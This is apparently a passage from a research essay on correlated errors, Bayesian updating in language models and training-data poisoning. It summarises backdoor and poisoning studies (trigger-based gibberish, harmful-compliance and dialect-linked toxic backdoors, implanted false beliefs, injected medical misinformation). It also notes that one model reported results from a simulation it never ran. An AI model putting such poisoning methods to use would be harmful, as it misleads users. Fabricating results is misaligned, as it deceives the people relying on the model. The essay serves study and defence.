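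The speed of light is an example. According to Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, the American physicist Raymond Birge began in 1929 to combine the best available measurements into recommended values. That year he gave the speed of light as 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second. By 1941, after several more experiments, he had lowered the figure to 299,776 ± 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so the new measurements had moved the recommended value from within one error bar of the truth to about four error bars away.

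One mistake can affect a whole series of observations, as it did in Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan timed oil drops moving through air and calculated the charge using a value for the air's viscosity that was slightly too low. The calculated charge was therefore too small for every drop, and timing more drops could not correct the error.

Biologists had a similar experience with human chromosomes. In the 1920s the American zoologist Theophilus Painter counted 48 chromosomes in sections of testis, instead of the correct 46. *Human karyotype, 1920s (2N = 48 (?))* (Carr 2020) attributes the mistake to a constriction in one pair, which made it look like two pairs. The figure stood for about 30 years, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Chromosomes in the old preparations lay crowded together, and the accepted figure influenced how later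 investigators interpreted what they saw.

Memorial University recounts that the technique improved by accident in 1952, when a technician in T. C. Hsu's laboratory washed cells in distilled water instead of salt solution, which made the nuclei swell and the chromosomes separate. Hsu still reported 48 chromosomes that year. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, describe refining Hsu's method on lung cells from human embryos. In late 1955 Joe Hin Tjio saw only 46 chromosomes on his slides, and the magazine Distillations reports that he counted more than 250 cells before he was certain that the textbooks were wrong. The earlier counts shared a method and an expectation, so three decades of agreement probably added little evidence to Painter's original observation.

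A more recent example is "vegetative electron microscopy", the meaningless phrase that probably came from badly scanned articles. It got past several people whose job was to catch mistakes. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that in November 2022 a Russian chemist pointed out that a peer-reviewed paper contained the phrase. When reporters asked the publisher Elsevier about a different paper, from 2024, a spokesperson said the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

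Snoswell and colleagues think language models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. When they prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with text from the original articles, it rated completions containing the phrase 2.2 times as likely as the next best option. Filtering out every document that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

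### Why a larger jury may not help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave an argument for trusting large groups, now called the *Condorcet jury theorem*. If each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

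Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's jury theorem suits jurors who each have separate evidence, whereas real jurors all hear the same evidence in court. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not change your prediction for the eleventh.

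In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, and each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal observer's verdict, but the probability that this verdict is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than 1. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, adding jurors does not correct the error because they all see the same hair.

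This limits how confident anyone can be in a verdict. For a very large jury, a vote to convict multiplies the prior odds of guilt by

P(evidence points to guilt | guilty) ÷ P(evidence points to guilt | innocent)

and by no more than that. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely. The odds of guilt are then at most 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If conviction requires 0.95, even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors is not enough. In a very large jury unanimity adds almost nothing, because a majority of the size one would expect from competent jurors already supports guilt just as strongly.

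In earlier models of dependent voting, jurors could follow an opinion leader or a common school of thought. Dietrich and List note that the probability of a correct majority still approached 1 in those models as the jury grew, though more slowly than with independent votes, unless the votes were too strongly correlated. When jurors share a body of evidence, that probability approaches a limit below 1.

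Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence. In the courtroom model, for example, fixing the evidence makes the votes independent. But if that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Documents in a corpus resemble these jurors when they all rest on one experiment, one archive or one news agency's report. A thousand articles about an experiment can settle what the experimenters found, but reading more of them will not reveal a fault in the apparatus.

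### Mistakes that language models share

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their errors can have common causes too. This matters for future training data because models now write some of it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for works that do not exist. Some references matched no known publication even before language models came into use, so the researchers counted only the increase above that earlier rate. They estimate that papers in four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In a sample of biology preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the suspect references remained in the published versions. Language models often train on the same open-access papers, so later models can learn these inventions as facts.

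*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often 349 models gave the same wrong answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, while random choice would have produced 13%. In a second collection, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

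Some of this agreement arises without a shared false belief, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, but traced some of the apparent shared errors to flaws in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models, allowing for each model's preference among the wrong options. It found signs of shared errors, but the evidence was weak, with as few as 12 shared wrong answers to examine.

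Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective sample size to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using only one model from each family did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The study took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so some of the errors are matters of judgement, but the effective number was also low, at 1.99, on another task with fixed answers.

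Smaller panels have done no better. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that its five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models that made trading calls on shares were worth only 1.03, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters.

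A majority vote among models can discard a correct answer that one of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The correlation also depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, although another group of models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's test, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Even within programming, models share some kinds of error more often than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the module names that models invented came from more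 than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names for software components. The study suggests that gaps in training data cause the shared inventions, while the others depend more on context.

These correlations compare models two at a time. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that such comparisons cannot determine how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right on each question. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-form answers, there were no correct answers from any model tested on 12.7% of the questions.

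Chen counted any wrong answer as a failure, so the models may have given different wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, models that are all wrong must also agree. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 such questions about the world's writing systems to four models, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. If a later model were trained on the answers to those 172 questions, its training data would contain four matching wrong answers to each question and no correct ones.

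## What language models learn from random and from consistent falsehoods

The effect of four matching wrong answers on a later model depends on how closely language models resemble an ideal Bayesian learner. Language models take in evidence in two ways. During training, every document slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called its *parameters*. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still use evidence in a user's prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Most tests of Bayesian updating study in-context learning, because the experimenter controls the evidence in the prompt and can calculate the right answer.

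### Updating on evidence in a prompt

Small transformers trained for a single task can closely match exact Bayesian inference on puzzles as well as on coin flips. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses tasks that have a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes one such task, where the network is shown part of a hidden one-to-one matching between two sets of symbols and must infer the rest. With ten symbols in each set, there are 3.6 million possible matchings, yet the uncertainty in the networks' predictions came within 0.1 bits of the exact Bayesian value.

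The evidence is more mixed for general-purpose language models, which learn from ordinary text. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models started with skewed priors, but with enough flips in the prompt, their predictions broadly followed the posterior. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to these priors and only a little to bad updating.

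An exact Bayesian predictor would ignore the order of the flips, because only the number of heads matters. Its predictions should also not drift, on average, when it continues the sequence and treats its own guesses as new data. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this second condition. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order affects the predictions and ask how much this reduces accuracy. The loss was small for a simple two-symbol sequence. After 256 examples, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian predictor, and one with 14 billion lost 0.011.

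They are larger when the evidence is verbal. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far a statement should shift its odds, and measured how far the odds moved. In one example, the speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers social observers. The correlation between expected and actual shifts rose with model size, from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But the odds moved too little in every model. Even in the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 only about doubled them. A learner that updated this weakly would still reach the wrong conclusion from the fifty reports on the compound, at odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

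Newer models do much better if they can reason before they answer. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models identify an invented protein from the results of experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the exact probabilities linking proteins to results. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct posterior within a few experiments, and the probability they gave to the right protein fell more than 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models computed the posterior almost perfectly. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. When it could execute code, it ran the simulation and did about as well as the Bayesian agent.

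Training can also directly improve how a model updates its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends one of three flights to a user and learns the user's preferences from five rounds of choices. An untuned model agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as random guessing would. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the flights users really chose, and 84% of the time after training on the Bayesian recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read approximate Bayesian beliefs about the user from the middle layers of the tuned models.

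Language models can come close to following Bayes' rule, but they don't do so reliably without reasoning or special training. Their best results come from problems where the prompt includes an exact description of how the evidence arises.

### Two answers to every problem

During training, nobody tells the model how reliable the documents are. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this case by training transformers from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

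The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would have a different kind of mistake. Under the false rule of multiplying only the first term in a bracket, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5, so the answer is 2x + 5, and the same mistake appears in every problem of this type.

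Krestnikov measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

With random errors, each problem had on average 12 possible wrong solutions. The corpus contains each problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50%, whether it puts the other half of the probability on the error it saw or spreads it over all the possible errors. A score above 50% therefore shows a preference for the correct answer that frequency cannot explain. Scores below 50% are harder to interpret, because a model that has not learned the mathematics also gets them.

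Earlier studies usually compared the correct solution with one wrong solution and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. This pairwise test favours the truth whenever errors vary. If half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among 12 errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies but can't predict which error will appear gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though the model has no bias towards correct solutions.

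| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, 9 points above the baseline. Its pairwise accuracy was 37 points above chance, which overstates the effect fourfold. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, built differently, assigned 59.4% to the correct solution.

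The smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus. Part of their shortfall comes from a flaw in the measurement, because small models spread probability over strings that never occurred. On a related set of problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned the correct answer a probability of only 64.1% even when trained on a corpus without errors, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. On the second corpus, a model with 12 million parameters already showed the preference.

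When the false solutions all followed one rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth, giving the correct solution the higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. The figures are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability. When the lengths were equal, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed mapping replaced names, turning every "France" into "Japan". The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

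Half of the solutions in the corpus follow the false rule, so a model minimizes log loss by giving that rule half of the probability. An accurate theory of the corpus includes both rules, and nothing in the corpus indicates which one is correct.

The models favored the false rule more often as its share of the solutions grew. When it supplied 60% of the solutions, they gave it the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, in 90% of pairs. Random errors had no such effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies.

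The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with the false rule. This gap is weaker evidence of a preference for truth than it appears, because when many different errors divide the remaining probability, the correct answer can be the most probable one without having gained any probability. With or without such a preference, random errors do less harm than a consistent false rule to a user who sees only the model's top answer.

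### The compression argument and its failed tests

Krestnikov designed the experiments around *minimum description length*, an idea from information theory. On this view, the best theory of a corpus is the one with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to state the theory plus the number needed to state the records given the theory. If a theory that takes L bits to state has a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, Bayes' rule gives the highest posterior to the theory with the shortest total description.

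Random errors take a long description because the learner has to memorise each one separately, whereas a false system needs only one rule, which may be no longer than the correct one. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore filter out random errors but not a consistent falsehood, and this is roughly what happened. By the same argument, the model should favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov tested this in two ways, and the prediction failed both times.

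One test increased the number of false rules. Each wrong solution followed a rule drawn at random from a list, so a full description of the corpus had to include which rule applied to each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Accuracy rose only because the models divided the probability of wrong solutions among more alternatives. An earlier version of the paper treated the rise as its main evidence for compression, and Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim.

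The other test kept a single false rule but made it longer. The rule added an offset to a product, taking the offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. In the largest model, the correct solution's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. Against every answer the table could have produced, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that has not learned the table spreads probability over its entries, so comparing the correct solution with only one entry makes that spread look like a preference for the truth.

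Krestnikov therefore uses the compression argument only as motivation for the study. The argument fits the contrast between random errors and one false rule, but the experiments did not measure compression, and other explanations could also fit.

The second test also produced an exception to the main finding. With only one entry in the table, the false rule adds the same offset every time, so it is as consistent as any rule in the main corpus. Yet the correct solution held 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest, and differences in length cannot explain this. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which consistent falsehoods a model will fail to filter out.

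### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggests that predictability matters more than length. Krestnikov tested the models on problems they had not seen, each time scoring the correct solution against the same kind of list, which had about 17 possible wrong answers per problem. He changed only the method for choosing which wrong answer to print in the corpus.

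When the choice was random, the models gave the correct solution 54.5 to 56.8% of the probability. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, which a model can learn, the share was 43.1 to 44.7%. When it depended on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6 to 49.2%. With a single false rule, the models were again evenly divided, at 49.3 to 50.7%.

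This does not mean the models switched to the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had a 65.1% share against the wrong answer selected by the digit. Its low overall share may mean only that the model was less certain of the mathematics, but the saved data cannot show which explanation is right. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on much more varied text. The result is still relevant to the running example, because all twenty planted reports contain the same error, "toxic", which makes their errors as predictable as possible.

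### What is true and what sounds true

Many widespread falsehoods survive because they sound right, so a useful model has to separate truth from plausibility. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, examined how this ability develops in OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families with public checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). In the prompt, they labelled obvious claims as true or false, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" (true) and "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). They then asked about claims whose plausibility is misleading, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

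During training, accuracy on these claims jumped up and down between checkpoints, as it did on several other tests where a superficial pattern conflicted with the right answer. In one arithmetic test, the answers to the sample questions happened to run 1, 2, 3. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, when it continued the pattern instead of doing the sum, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

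Wen and colleagues found that a single further training step barely changed the answers, so the swings are not step-to-step noise. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but did not remove them. Larger models did better on easy tasks but showed the same instability on harder ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for limited room in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which kind the model uses, but this remains a conjecture. Whatever the cause, more training on the same mixture of text doesn't reliably make a model better at distinguishing true claims from ones that only sound true, and the final checkpoint may not be the best.

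### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also teach a finished model a specific falsehood and see how far it spreads. In *synthetic document finetuning*, an AI writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers set in a world where the false claim is true, and the model then trains on them. The documents all tell the same story, so the falsehood is consistent. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Because the model sees the false text all at once at the end of training, the experiments show what such text can do but not how much of it a web corpus would have to contain to have the same effect.

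Slocum and colleagues use "belief" for a claim that the model applies in other tasks, maintains when challenged and represents internally much as it represents facts. One false claim they implanted was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning this claim, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. In tests like these, the models generally answered as if the implanted claims were true, except for the most absurd ones.

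Most of the beliefs also withstood pressure. When the researchers told the model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. Another AI then argued against the claim over four turns, and the model often argued back with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference, and a Qwen model built for such reasoning rarely changed sides partway through. Slocum and colleagues caution that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned. Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones.

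The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model with both true and false implanted claims, picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

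More plausible false claims were also easier to implant. The probability that the original model gave a claim accounted for around 60% of the variation in success on most measures. It was easy to implant a false report that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a rival league. A claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, was only partly implanted. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A Bayesian learner would depend on the prior in a similar way, since an improbable theory needs more evidence. Training on more documents did help to implant the absurd claims.

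Training repeatedly on a small set of documents taught models the more plausible claims about as well as training once on a large set, so repeated text had much the same effect as new evidence. Varied documents helped models apply a claim to related questions but made little difference to their answers to direct ones. Documents also worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly, but making them more realistic mattered much less.

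Labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed the false statements. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly, the models could tell from the notice that the documents were false, but training on them still implanted the claims. Part of the reason may be that log loss penalises a model for predicting the text below the notice badly, whether or not that text is true.

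Labels did work when the researchers turned the documents into conversations that began by telling the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer made the claims. Putting the same instruction above an ordinary document weakened the model's belief in the claims but did not always prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the falsehood as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

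A finetuned model might likewise be playing a role when it repeats an implanted claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this possibility and notes that establishing what a model believes is as hard after such training as before. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against the role-playing explanation. Models they had only told to pretend dropped the claim when asked to scrutinise their reasoning, while most finetuned models kept it.

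## Planted documents: poisoning experiments and propaganda networks

Slocum and colleagues could show a model 40,000 false documents per claim at the end of its training. An outsider who wants to mislead a model usually has to publish documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. The number of documents the outsider needs depends less on the size of the training corpus than on how many honest documents it contains about the same question.

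### The same 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Earlier experiments measured planted text as a percentage of the corpus. Large models look hard to poison by that measure, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, and in the main comparison the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random.

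The planted documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. Here the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled, and with 250 planted documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed.

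The 250 documents had the same effect on every model, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, about a twentyfold difference. A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. At planting rates from 0.1% to 5%, its success depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had seen. The same was true of a backdoor that made a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples in the chatbot's additional training from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

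Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the realistic further training that turns a model into a chatbot. More training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They also left open whether complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, needs more documents. None of their backdoors taught a model a false claim about the world, so 250 is not an estimate of how many documents it takes to teach a model that a harmless compound is toxic.

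### Why the size of the corpus can drop out

Elimination by likelihood explains how a fixed number of documents can be enough. Take two theories of the corpus. According to the "ordinary" theory, text continues normally in every context. The "exception" theory is identical except that gibberish follows the trigger. For any document without the trigger, the two theories assign the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A trillion such documents multiply the odds by 1 a trillion times. Only the planted documents can change them:

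posterior odds of the exception = prior odds × rᵏ

Here k is the number of planted documents and r is the likelihood ratio each contributes. The number of clean documents does not appear.

Suppose the prior odds are 100 bits against the exception, because such a specific rule is improbable, and each planted document adds half a bit in its favour. The exception becomes the more probable theory after 200 planted documents, whether the rest of the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. These numbers are invented, but the threshold wouldn't depend on the size of the corpus with any others either.

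This argument assumes that the clean text has no bearing on the trigger. But thousands of other odd strings on the web have no effect on the text that follows them, and a learner might infer that this one probably has none either. Clean data would then lower the exception's prior probability, and the threshold could rise with the size of the corpus. Souly and colleagues saw little sign of this over the range they tested.

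The argument also does not explain why the number was about 250. An exact Bayesian learner would probably have needed far fewer documents, since even one passage with hundreds of random tokens is extremely unlikely if text always continues normally. But neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their parameters. When Souly and colleagues packed more planted documents into each adjustment, the attack needed more planted documents in total, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. The German backdoor also departed from Bayes' rule when it weakened. The later clean text contained no direct evidence about the trigger, and an exact learner would not forget what it had learned merely because the evidence was old.

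A dialect can also act as a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on data in which a few prompts in African American Vernacular English had toxic replies. The models became much more toxic when users wrote in that dialect, at a poisoning rate as low as 1% in the smaller model, while their replies to standard English changed comparatively little. The clean examples evidently did little to prevent toxic replies to the dialect.

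### Planting a belief that honest documents contradict

The calculation changes when honest documents address the same question. In the compound example, an honest report adds 1.2 bits for the truth on average, and a planted one removes 2. The falsehood therefore wins, on average, when

2 × planted reports > 1.2 × honest reports

or when there are more than 0.6 planted reports for every honest one. Thirty honest reports can withstand up to 18 planted ones, so the twenty in the fifty-report example were just enough. Against 30,000 honest reports, an attacker would need more than 18,000. If there are no honest reports, one planted report gives odds of 4 to 1 for the falsehood and five give odds of about 1,000 to 1.

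A backdoor is an extreme case of the last situation, because the attacker picks a context that nobody else has written about. Limits in robust statistics are usually given as a fraction of the data, and the relevant fraction here is the share of false records among those that concern one question.

Before the work on fixed numbers, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tried to plant beliefs without a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text, and then turned them into chatbots. The planted text gave wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons and recommended one product over another in 50 more. When asked about the same comparisons in new wording, the poisoned chatbots favoured the planted answers more often than clean chatbots did. The largest model told a user that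 Texas is slightly smaller than California, although Texas is much larger.

Zhang and colleagues used a large amount of poisoned text. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it came to 100 million tokens, or at least a million per comparison on average, whereas the 250 documents that created a backdoor contained about 420,000 in total. They tried smaller amounts only for a gibberish backdoor, which survived the chatbot training at 0.001%. Their experiment therefore shows that a planted belief can outlast that training, but not how little text is enough to plant one. A backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not measurably survive. They also note that their models had seen only about 5% of the training data that a full version would get.

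Zhang and colleagues argue that a dose of 0.1% was realistic, because an earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia before its contents were copied for training. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of the public corpus they used.

A 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, the simulated attack that NYU Langone describes, found effects at a much lower dose. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers say that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information at that dose, and that poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

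These effects are serious in medicine but partial. A successful backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while the vaccine articles changed a few answers in every hundred. Competition from honest text would explain the difference, though the two studies also measured different things. Even for a subject as widely covered as vaccines, 0.001% of the whole corpus can be a much larger share of the text on that subject. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the corpus, the planted articles would be about a tenth of it.

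The medical researchers estimated that an attack on Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They multiplied their own number of articles by 20 because Llama 2's corpus is 20 times larger than theirs. That estimate is too high if planted beliefs behave like backdoors. The compound example suggests that the multiplication is roughly right for vaccines, since a corpus 20 times larger probably contains about 20 times as much honest text about them, but not for a disease that hardly anyone has written about. To settle this, someone would have to repeat Souly and colleagues' experiment with false medical claims instead of gibberish.

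The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. A general benchmark has few questions on any one subject, so a model can pass it while giving false answers about the subject an attacker chose. The researchers therefore compared models' answers with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models produced. It relies on the attacker not having altered the database.

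### State media in training text

Governments publish much more text than these experimenters planted, and they do not need to hide it. However, this text makes up little of the English-language web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* estimates that state media supplied 0.36% of the pages in a large English corpus in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. These figures include editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC, and they count only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere.

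The makeup of that small share changed more. Outlets whose governments control their editorial line published 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The paper uses each outlet's 2025 classification for every year, so some of its labels are wrong for earlier years, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Much of the rise came after 2024 and happened because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages for training. The number of pages from these publishers fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Planted documents can thus gain influence without becoming more numerous when honest ones disappear from the corpus.

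Coverage can also be lopsided on particular subjects. The same paper compared English-language articles from state-controlled outlets in the two countries and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. It sorted the statements in them into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of these contained statements only from the Russian outlets. Other publishers will have written about many of those topics, so the count overstates how many subjects only Russian state outlets covered. Coverage in the two countries' own languages was much more even, with statements from both sides on 236 of 247 topics.

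These figures measure how much text there is, not its influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a direct test of influence by Waight and colleagues, who gave a model further training on Chinese state-coordinated media. The model became more favourable toward the Chinese government, so text in a corpus can have this effect in principle. It is harder to establish how much of a commercial chatbot's attitude comes from such text, because developers also shape their models' answers after the main training.

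### Learned in training or found by search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt, so a false page can influence an answer without having been in the training data. A better search will remove a falsehood that came from such a page, but one learned in training can appear even with search switched off.

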